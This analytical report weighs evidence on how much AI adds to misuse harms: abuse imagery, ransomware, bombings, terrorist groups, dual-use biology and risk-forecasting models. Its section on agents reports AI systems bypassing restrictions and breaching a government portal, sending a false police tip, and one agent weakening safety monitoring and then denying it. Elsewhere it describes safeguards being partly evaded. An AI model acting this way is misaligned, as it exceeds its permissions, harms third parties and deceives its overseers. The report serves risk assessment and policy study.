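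AI is more likely to add to the harm from child sexual abuse images than to the harm from fraud. Making a new photograph of abuse requires someone to abuse a child in front of a camera, but a person with an AI model can make a new sexual image of a particular child from ordinary pictures. The IWF says this now takes little time or skill. The image harms the child it depicts even if the person viewing it would otherwise have looked at something else.

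Reports from children support this. Under-18s in Britain can ask a service called Report Remove to take down sexual images of them, and since 2025 they have been able to indicate that an image is fake. In 2025, 397 reports included an image the child believed was fake, about a fifth of all submissions. There were 420 in the first half of 2026, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). At that rate, the total for 2026 will be more than double that for 2025.

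"Fake" includes images edited without AI, and more children may have learned about the service or the new option. The increase is still good evidence of harm, because each report comes from a child who believes someone has made a false image of them. It is weaker evidence of how much AI has added, since people could already make such images with ordinary editing software. The total is also incomplete, because a child can't report an image that its maker kept private.

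These services count only images of children, so their figures can't show how much AI has added to the older problem of sexual images made of adults without their consent.

### How one company's scans became an AI surge

American figures appear to show a far larger increase. Technology companies in the US must report suspected abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is about 7% of the 21.3 million reports of all kinds in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

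Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports after searching its AI training data for matches with known abuse images. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, examined the reports from the first half of 2025. Amazon had sent about 380,000 of them and said that none involved AI-generated material. They concerned old photographs of real victims. In all of 2024, Amazon made only 64,195 reports of any kind, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

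The confusion arose because the form for reporting child sexual abuse material has a single box for "Generative AI". Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* explains that a company may tick it for an image made by a model, a text request to make one, or an old image in training data. A company that searches its training data more carefully can therefore cause a surge in AI-related reports even if nobody has made a new image.

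NCMEC says Amazon's reports contained no information that could help to identify an offender or victim. Without them, there were still about 400,000 AI-linked reports, six times as many as in 2024. But companies said the user had made or possessed AI abuse material in only a little over 7,000 reports, and had tried to make it by uploading a file in more than 30,000. Those two categories measure the harm much more directly, and yearly counts of them would be far more useful than the total number of AI-linked reports.

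### Ransomware and data breaches

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. The FBI received 3,729 complaints about it in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The figures since then show no clear change in trend, and AI is almost absent from them.

| Complaints to the FBI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Mentioning AI in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 2,825 | 3,156 | 3,611 | 16 |
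| Data breach | 3,727 | 3,204 | 3,963 | 60 |

Only 16 of the ransomware complaints to the FBI (0.4%) mention AI, and those victims reported no losses. Attackers may use AI more often than this, because a ransom note and a locked screen don't show the victim whether a model wrote the program or found the way in. Most of the banned accounts that Anthropic studied had used Claude to develop malware, so the FBI's figure probably reflects what victims know more than how often attackers use AI.

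Because the AI label is so unreliable for ransomware, we would have to look for AI's effect in the total number of complaints, which varies too much from year to year for us to see it. If AI had caused 10% more ransomware attacks in 2025 than there would otherwise have been, that would mean about 330 extra complaints. Complaints rose by 455 that year and by 331 the year before, so an effect of that size could easily be present or absent.

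The financial losses are even less informative. Reported ransomware losses fell from $59.6 million in 2023 to $12.5 million in 2024, then rose to $32.3 million. As the FBI acknowledges, these amounts leave out lost business and repair costs, and some organisations report no loss at all. A few large victims' decisions about whether to report can change the total more than a new hacking tool would. Evidence of AI use in a break-in is mostly in the attackers' own files and logs, so investigators have to look for it case by case.

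## Case reports on intent and capability

Very few people commit mass violence, perhaps because hardly anyone wants to. On this view, harm comes from the few who do, and a chatbot is a tool like any other. Another explanation is that many more people want to than are able to. If so, a chatbot that gives them the capability removes the main obstacle.

After a soldier blew up a vehicle in Las Vegas in January 2025, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that "ChatGPT is a tool" and that worrying about the chatbot distracts people from asking why he did it (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?*, 2025). The Berkman Klein Center's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) quotes a related argument by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that trying to make a model nobody can misuse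 is "like trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things". They argue that the danger of a request depends largely on its context, which an attacker can easily keep from the model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds the second view. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he argues that unskilled, disturbed people might gain the most if AI made mass killing much easier, and says biology worries him most.

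Both sides can accept that an attack needs a motive and the means, but they disagree about which is scarcer. If attackers can already get the means, a chatbot saves them some time, and finding dangerous people will do more good than restricting models. If they can't, restricting the model may stop the attack. Which is scarcer could also differ between a car bomb and a virus.

### Two bombings in the United States

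Matthew Livelsberger, an Army Green Beret, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on January 1, 2025, just before it exploded. The blast slightly injured seven people and did almost no damage to the hotel, according to the Associated Press article *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025). Shortly before the trip to Las Vegas, he asked ChatGPT about buying and setting off an explosive sold for target practice, and asked whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

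Police released some of Livelsberger's questions to ChatGPT but none of its answers, according to Information Age's *ChatGPT used to plan Vegas Cybertruck blast*, so a reporter at the Las Vegas Review-Journal put the same 22 questions to ChatGPT. It answered 21 in detail, and the exercise took less than eight minutes. OpenAI said the information was already public. Andrew Maynard, who studies new technologies at Arizona State University, also saw nothing that Livelsberger couldn't have found elsewhere.

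In the newspaper's test, the safeguards did not stop these questions. To measure uplift, someone would also have had to look up the answers with a search engine. If each question took five minutes, the search would have taken a little under two hours, and ChatGPT would have saved about 100 minutes. That is unlikely to have decided whether the attack took place, especially since a special forces soldier probably already knew a lot about weapons.

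The second bombing did far more damage. On May 17, 2025, Guy Bartkus blew up a car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself, injuring others and wrecking the building. Officials called it possibly the largest bomb scene ever in Southern California (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025, *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*).

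Records from an AI chat application show that, almost four months before the attack, Bartkus researched how to make powerful explosions with the chemical he later had in large quantities. He also had human help, according to the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. Prosecutors alleged that Daniel Park, who shared his views, sent him about 180 pounds of the chemical and paid for another 90. Park arrived three days after the chat and stayed with him for two weeks, during which the two men ran experiments in the garage.

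Agents who searched Park's home found several recipes for explosives, including one that matched the mixture used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. According to the complaint, as reported in The Blaze's *FBI arrests alleged accomplice in Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*, Park first bought the chemical in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

If these allegations are true, Bartkus would have had a supplier, a working partner and a recipe at least 30 years old even without the chatbot. With the chatbot but not Park, he would have needed to find the materials himself. The chatbot may have saved him time or corrected a mistake, but the Justice Department's account doesn't include its answers.

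In both bombings, the chatbot gave ordinary help and the attacker already had a motive, which fits the view of a chatbot as a tool. However, what a chatbot adds to information available elsewhere depends on where the attacker would have looked. Someone can search online for information about explosives without being asked why, but a gun-shop owner or a chemist might ask, and might then call the police. A chatbot therefore gives more privacy to someone who would otherwise have had to ask a person, even if the facts are the same.

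### Armed groups with a particular gap

Organised groups have more time than lone attackers, and often some experience, so they can use more specialised help. In November 2025, a car explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi killed 11 people. Indian investigators say one of the accused, a militant group's engineer, had asked ChatGPT how to make rocket-propelled explosives (Small Wars Journal, *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual*, 2026). Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors extremists online, also found that the group had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making (McElroy, *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, 2026). The questions described in the charges were about rockets, but the bomb that killed people was in a car, so ChatGPT may have contributed to the group's weapons programme without contributing to those deaths.

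Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, has collected much more detailed evidence on the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, from 57 interviews with 27 former members. They described using AI for weapons, tactics, security and reviews of past missions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes one former fighter on AI's appeal: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

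Boko Haram was fighting long before chatbots existed, so it didn't need AI to want violence or to begin it. If former members' accounts are right, AI helped experienced fighters make fewer mistakes. This is a form of uplift that a study would miss if it measured only whether the group could already build bombs. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the help as limited to planning and troubleshooting, and notes that Juelich acknowledges the study's limits. Former members can misremember or exaggerate, and nobody can compare their units with similar ones that had no AI.

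One faction used AI to learn how to jump trenches on motorcycles, as fighters had seen in a film. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight managed the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. A chatbot can also lead a group to lose people and time to a bad idea, so how often a group uses AI doesn't show whether it gained overall.

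The strongest case for the capability view is a group in Yemen that Anthropic found working on a guided rocket and longer-range missiles. Its members already had the hardware and knew how to work with it, but used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software. They ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

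The purpose of a ballistic missile with a range of over 2,000 kilometres is clear, and software engineers who can write guidance code are much harder to find than a recipe for explosives. In this case, a model seems to have supplied expertise the group lacked. Anthropic can't tell how long the group would have needed to recruit an engineer or get help from a foreign state, and it has no evidence that the group ended up with a working weapon. The ban didn't undo everything, because the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude.

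### When a chatbot may affect the motive

So far, participants in the dispute have assumed that a person already has a motive and that a chatbot affects only the means. That assumption is doubtful for some recent attacks, in which the means were simple.

In May 2025, a 16-year-old in Finland stabbed three girls at school after spending months using a chatbot to work on a manifesto and a plan, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A knife attack takes no technical knowledge, so if the chatbot contributed, it probably did so by helping the boy develop his ideas or keeping him focused on them. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argues that chatbots can shape grievance and intent even when no extremist is directing the conversation.

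The case with the most evidence is the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada in February 2026, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned an account linked to the shooter over concerns about violence. It did not tell the police because it saw no sign of an imminent attack, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In December, lawyers for victims filed an amended lawsuit that quotes the chats. They allege that ChatGPT helped the shooter avoid detection (ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026)). They also allege that it helped with 3D-printing a gun part and generated elaborate scenarios of mass shootings (CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026)). The filings also describe warnings inside OpenAI (McQue's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an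 attack and avoid detection* (2026)).

These are claims by one side in a lawsuit, though quoted logs are better evidence than a witness's memory. The chatbot may have encouraged the fantasy, supplied practical help, or only been where an already determined person wrote down their thoughts, and the logs would look much the same in each case. Like a diary full of violent plans, they are evidence of the person's state of mind but don't show what caused it. But a chatbot also replies, and the experiments on persuasion found that its replies can change people's opinions on policy. Researchers can't ethically test whether those replies can also move someone towards murder.

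Prosecutors in Florida believe ChatGPT advised the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Metro Vaartha's *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan mass shooting*, they say the advice covered the weapon and where and when he would find the most victims. The accused has pleaded not guilty and OpenAI denies responsibility, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1487*. A student would know when a campus is busy, so the advice on timing may have added little. As at Tumbler Ridge, the families complain partly that OpenAI could see the conversations and raised no alarm.

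That complaint makes sense even if the model added no capability. A provider can sometimes learn that a user is planning a murder, whereas a library never learns this about a reader. For attacks with easily available weapons, a provider may prevent more harm by recognising intent than by withholding facts. It would also have to decide how many people it is willing to report to the police for violent talk that leads to nothing.

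### Five biologists whose purpose nobody could establish

Intent was far harder to recognise in the five biology cases that Anthropic published in September 2026. All involved trained scientists whose work could have served either medicine or weapons.

| Research | Possible benefit | Possible harm | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Vaccines and treatments | A more dangerous virus | Refused to help write the grant application, but later edited related papers |
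| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Early warning of a natural pandemic | A strain that could cause one | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing, using weaker models |
| How poxviruses disable immune defences | Weakened viruses | Stronger ones | Wrote a complete grant application in about an hour |
| A catalogue of animal venoms and a tool to improve them | Painkillers and antidepressants | Paralysing agents | Helped build both, mostly without being blocked |
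| Redesigned toxins for a national research programme | Mostly therapeutic, as described | New toxic agents | Helped with the design and with deliberately vague progress reports |

Anthropic was suspicious because the chikungunya work was to take place at a military research institute and the scientists reached Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. But Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm.

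Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, offers innocent explanations for most of these signs (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). The diseases occur naturally and threaten public health, and the US military also funds research on infections that could affect its troops. Scientists may hide their location because their work is secret, or because they want the same tools as colleagues abroad. Before drawing a conclusion, Koblentz would want the researchers' publications, their funding and other evidence of a weapons programme, and a chat log contains little of that.

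Even complete honesty from the scientists might not have settled the matter. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work and would have passed a perfect lie detector test. In such a programme, the people in charge are the ones who intend harm, and they may never use the chatbot.

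These cases fit neither position well. A scientist with a virology laboratory isn't the unskilled person Amodei worries about, and Claude probably mainly saved time. Anthropic judges that its weaker models gave the bird flu researcher limited, mostly clerical help. An application written in an hour might otherwise have taken weeks, but the experiments it describes would still take months or years. The view that harm comes from people who want to cause it may well be true here too, but it has little practical use for a company that can't identify those people.

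### Safeguards that try to judge the user

A content filter can't solve this problem alone, because the same words may come from a vaccine developer or a weapon-maker. People can also split a harmful question into harmless-looking ones. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) gives the example of a question about making a virus harder for the immune system to detect, split into several textbook questions about antibodies. A filter that refused all of those would make the chatbot useless to most biologists.

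Inferring intent from conversations can also flag many innocent people when few users mean harm. Suppose 10,000 biologists ask dual-use questions and ten of them mean harm. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag about 509 people, of whom 500 are innocent. Real classifiers may do worse, since a careful attacker will imitate harmless users. Anthropic notes that users who openly declare a harmful purpose tend to be less sophisticated.

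Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, with checks on the person's account and institution. These checks can establish whether the laboratory exists, whether the person works there and whether anyone oversees the experiments, so access doesn't depend on judging the person's intent. They also give investigators someone to hold responsible if things go wrong.

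Such checks would mostly exclude anonymous users and novices, who have the most capability to gain. They would do much less to stop a trained insider. For example, the senior army researcher whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would presumably have passed. The checks would also shut out honest scientists in excluded countries, though a state that wanted access could set up a respectable institute to apply for it.

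Content filters still have a use. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it. The bird flu case supports this, because Anthropic's filters blocked such work on its stronger models and the researcher had to use weaker ones. The company didn't need to know the purpose of the research to limit its help. The chikungunya case shows the limits of filters, because the scientists' platform sent their refused requests to another company's model.

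Someone also has to decide which research is too dangerous. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI are in an uncomfortable position when people expect them to make such value judgements for society without democratic oversight. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, quoted by Gounder, points out that Anthropic's efforts were voluntary and that no US policy requires developers to test models for biological risks of national importance.

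### Agents that nobody asked to cause harm

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which no user had intended harm. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. In June, one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

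Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behaviour by Claude on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude bypassed a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. The company judged the overall impact to be minimal, but cut off live internet access for its internal tests.

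The tool view doesn't easily explain these cases, because no person acted maliciously. Its defenders could reply that people deployed the agents carelessly, much as a driver can be at fault without meaning to hit anyone. Capability mattered, because a model that can only answer questions can't break into a portal. But these agents had more ability than their tasks needed, whereas the capability argument is about would-be attackers who have too little.

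A careless employee seems a natural baseline for the risk from an AI agent. Employees open files they shouldn't, send forms to the wrong place and ignore rules that slow them down, and organisations have long managed this with passwords, supervision and the threat of dismissal. If an agent does work that an employee would otherwise have done, the two can reasonably be compared by how many incidents each causes per task.

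The comparison is less fair in other respects. Most careless employees couldn't breach a government portal, so the right counterpart is a careless employee with a hacker's skills, whom a sensible manager would supervise closely. An employee also usually knows that a false murder tip could lead to prosecution. Investigators can ask an employee afterward what they did, but agents may give unreliable answers. In October, OpenAI described one that had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. Employees lie too, but one employee's dishonesty is weak evidence that others are dishonest, while copies of one model may all share the same fault.

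The volume of work makes an even bigger difference. Suppose employees do 10,000 tasks a year and cause one serious incident. The company replaces them with agents that cause a tenth as many incidents per task. Because the agents are cheap, the company has them do 5 million tasks a year, which leads to about 50 incidents. The agents are safer on the original 10,000 tasks, and nearly all the incidents come from work that nobody would have done before. Both the rate per task and the yearly total are reasonable measures, but a company that reports only the rate will make the risk look much smaller.

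For some tasks, the alternative to an agent is an ordinary script rather than a person. A company might use a script to collect data from websites, and the script would normally stop with an error message when it reached a page it couldn't open. Compared with a script, an agent's tendency to look for another way in is an entirely new risk.

### What a single case can prove

One case is enough to show that something is possible. The Medicare breach showed that an agent can break into a government system without a malicious user, and the Yemen case showed that a weapons group can get guidance software written despite a company's safeguards. The two American bombings show only that violent people consult chatbots and sometimes get answers. Tests without any attacker can show that too. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) says that the US Government Accountability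 Office reported in November 2026 that four leading chatbots had produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them.

Case reports can't show how common such help is. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a think tank in The Hague, has identified at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, according to its *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026). Without the total number of plots, that count can't be turned into a rate, and even a rate wouldn't show how often chatbots helped. Broekaret and Clarke describe a theory that violent extremists adopt technologies that are cheap, simple and sold to the general public, and chatbots fit that description. If half the adults in a country use chatbots and attackers use them at the same rate, chatbots will turn up in about half of all plots even if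 they never help anyone.

The known cases are also a skewed sample. Investigators find chats on the devices of people who were caught or who died, and reporters write about the chats that sound alarming. The sample probably leaves out plotters who gave up after a chatbot gave them bad advice, and plotters who used a downloaded model and wiped the computer.

The hardest thing to learn from a case is what would have happened without the chatbot. Investigators could narrow the possibilities if they published more than the questions the attacker asked. The attacker's search history might show that they had already found the same answer, or had looked for it for weeks without success. Comparing the chatbot's replies with what the attacker then built or bought would show whether the plan changed. Police in Las Vegas released neither the replies nor such a comparison.

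Researchers could also compare plots that involved chatbots with similar ones that didn't, but they would learn little from a dozen cases. If a third of plots normally succeed, six or more out of twelve would succeed by chance alone about 18% of the time. The people who turn to a chatbot may also be the ones with no accomplice to ask, who would have been more likely to fail anyway.

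## Forecasts and numerical risk models

A laboratory trial can suggest that a model makes people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a task. To turn that into a risk, an analyst has to combine it with things no trial measures, such as how many people would attempt an attack. The usual method is to multiply:

expected harm per year = number of possible attackers × chance that each one tries that year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds

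In a hypothetical case with ten attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. If an AI model makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the figure rises to 0.14. If the model also doubles the number of attempts, because an attack now looks easier, it rises to 0.28, or about one every three and a half years. A trial could measure only the change in the chance of success, because its organisers decide how many people take part.

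The 1.4-fold estimate from the Active Site trial is also uncertain and applies to a single task. If a model multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of five independent steps, the whole attack would become 5.4 times as likely to succeed. If it helped with only one step, the attack would become 1.4 times as likely to succeed.

### Who is in the pool

Estimates of the risk depend heavily on whom the analyst counts as a possible attacker. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that a lone attacker, or a group of up to five, starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It compares the present with a hypothetical future in which AI passes two tests. In the first, a trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or technology to make a virus as complex as influenza. In the second, an expert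 panel judges AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. The Active Site trial did not find a gain as large as the first test requires with the models of mid-2025.

The table shows Righetti's central values, first without and then with such an AI. The last column multiplies them together.

| Group | People | Could make the virus | Of those, would try in a given year | Expected attempts per year by people who could make it |
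|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 per million | 0.009 → 0.018 |
| Science and technology graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 per million | 0.006 → 0.132 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 per million | 0.002 → 0.040 |

When everyone is counted, AI increases the number of capable attempts elevenfold, and the biologists' share of them falls from over half to under a tenth. An analyst who counted only the biologists would conclude that AI doubles the number.

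Part of the rise comes from Righetti's assumption that people without a biology PhD become twice as likely to try once AI can help them. If their willingness stayed the same, the number of capable attempts would rise about sixfold instead of elevenfold. No trial has measured AI's effect on willingness, and it would be hard to design one that could.

The full model adds the chance that someone stops the attacker, the chance that the virus spreads, and a wide range for every value. It estimates the risk of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year without the AI and about 1% with it. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, although in almost every year there would be none. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their own median estimates were 0.1% without the AI and 0.6% with it. These are reassuringly close to the model's figures, but the reviewers had just read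 those figures, and people tend to stay near numbers they have just seen.

### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) divides a biological attack into a chain of steps from intention to attack, all of which an actor must complete. It assumes that weak actors are very common, that powerful ones are very rare, and that power improves the chance of success at each step. In this model, an attack would most likely come from a powerful actor, because a weak actor's small chance of success at each step becomes tiny when multiplied over many steps. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

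As a simplified example, suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 20% chance of completing any one step, ten strong actors each have a 90% chance, and everyone tries once.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes by weak actors | Expected successes by strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 80 | 7.3 |

A model that did two of the steps for its user would effectively shorten the chain. A modest gain at every step could have a similar result. If the weak actors' chance of completing each of six steps rose from 20% to 30%, their expected successes would rise from 0.6 to 7.3, more than the strong actors achieve.

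All this changes if one step is much harder than the others. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that the hardest step is finding out whether a new organism will spread. This depends mostly on the environment the organism enters, so nobody can predict it from the design, and only a large, well-funded programme could find out by testing. On this view AI doesn't remove the obstacle, because the missing information isn't in any book or database. Montague estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones, but the figure comes from an argument, not a measurement.

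If Montague is right, one factor in the risk calculation stays close to zero for weak actors, however much help they get in the laboratory. But the argument is about new organisms. Righetti's main estimate does not require AI to discover a new virus, and it gives an attack a one-in-five chance of growing into an epidemic. Much of the disagreement is therefore about that probability, and trials of laboratory skill can't settle it.

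### How SaferAI models a cyberattack

Cybercrime is common enough that some past rates are available. In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and applied the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* to nine kinds of attack, including a ransomware attack on a small company.

The team began by choosing nine scenarios from hundreds of possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. It favoured combinations that had been common in the past and dropped unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking a power grid. It also dropped any in which it expected AI to make no difference. The nine scenarios are therefore not a representative sample of cybercrime, and their average would probably overstate the effect of AI.

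Each scenario has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage in dollars when it does. The chance of success is itself a product, with one term for each step that the attack can't do without:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of completing a step after completing the earlier ones. If an attack has eight steps, each with a 90% chance, the overall chance of success is 43%. If an attacker can try two independent routes to the same goal, with chances of 30% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%.

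The team took baseline values from crime data, security companies' reports and past cases, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. A specialist then checked each scenario. The team tested one specialist by planting false values for three of twelve probabilities, and the specialist objected to all three. Much of the data the team needed isn't public, because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet about successful attacks.

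The team then estimated each factor for attackers who have help from AI. There is little direct evidence, so it used scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, as a guide. It asked experts to suppose that a particular task was the hardest an AI could reliably solve, and to estimate each factor on that assumption. The ransomware scenario had ten factors and five tasks for each, so every expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. They first made their estimates alone, then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again.

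Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates. In each run it picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. Many runs produced a spread of possible yearly losses instead of a single figure.

### Results for nine scenarios

This process took so much of the experts' time that the team used it for only one scenario. For the others, it had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented security specialists instead. The table shows how the models' estimates of yearly losses changed when attackers had the best AI of October 2025. Attacker levels run from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most capable states).

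| Attack | Attacker's level | Estimated losses with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 1 | Higher, with the largest rise |
| Data theft with bought passwords | 2 | Higher |
| Breaking into networks with phishing and password-stealing software | 2 | Higher |
| Flooding a website with traffic | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against small companies | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against large companies | 3 | Lower |
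| Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | 4 | Higher |
| Espionage | 5 | Lower |

The two decreases are probably not real. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way, but a spy agency could stop using a tool that slowed it down. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline. If a baseline allows a small chance of enormous damage and the new range leaves it out, the average falls even when the best guess stays the same.

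The models show no consistent link between an attacker's level and how much the attacker gains from AI. The hacking trial by Yu and colleagues is better evidence on this point because it measured what people did, and it found that typical participants gained most. The models also show no clear sign that AI leads ransomware groups to move from small companies to large ones.

Human and simulated experts both estimated the risk in a scenario of ransomware attacks on small companies. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences compound because the estimates are multiplied together, so if three quantities are each half as large, the total is an eighth as large. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was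 in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

It isn't obvious which group was closer to the truth. The simulated experts sometimes lowered their estimates when told that the AI could solve a harder task, which makes no sense, since it could still solve the easier ones. The people made odd estimates too, and one gave a figure with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing. The human average also depended on a few very high values. If four experts expect losses to double and a fifth expects them to rise fiftyfold, the average is a nearly twelvefold rise.

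*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. Its estimates are for a world in which every attacker makes full use of AI without any safeguards, so they are closer to an upper limit for that generation of models than to a forecast. Models have become much better at hacking since then, so the paper's second set of estimates, for an AI that solves every task in both benchmarks, is probably a better guide to late 2026. The losses in that set are higher than in the first.

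### Expert forecasts of an epidemic

Researchers can also ask people to estimate the final probability directly, instead of multiplying its factors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then did so again under different assumptions about AI.

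| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protections against misuse of models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last row shows the forecast if developers keep the weights of leading models closed and stop users from bypassing safeguards, and if the law requires synthetic DNA companies to check their customers and orders. Based on these medians, the protections together would remove about nine-tenths of the risk AI adds. The forecast depends on people being unable to get around these protections.

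Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already did. The experts had badly underestimated the speed of progress, but that doesn't show whether they were right about its consequences.

When Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters after o3's result, the median estimate for a similar event was again 0.3%, not the 1.5% that the first survey would suggest. The two surveys used different panels and wording, so they don't strictly contradict each other. A plausible explanation is that the first panel expected models that succeeded on the written test to give more practical help than they did.

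Parry and colleagues also asked how a more worrying result in a repeat of the Active Site trial would change the forecast. If 25% of novices with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without, the median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. So a fivefold gain in the laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk. This could happen if novices account for a quarter of the total risk, because multiplying their part by five and leaving the rest unchanged doubles the total. If half of the novices with models succeeded, the forecast rose to 1.3%.

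### Broader forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 on all kinds of harm from AI. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Fewer expected it to come from deliberate use of AI as a weapon, so only part of the 62% concerns misuse.

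The survey also compared a future of slow AI progress with one in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030.

| Median expert's forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
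| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

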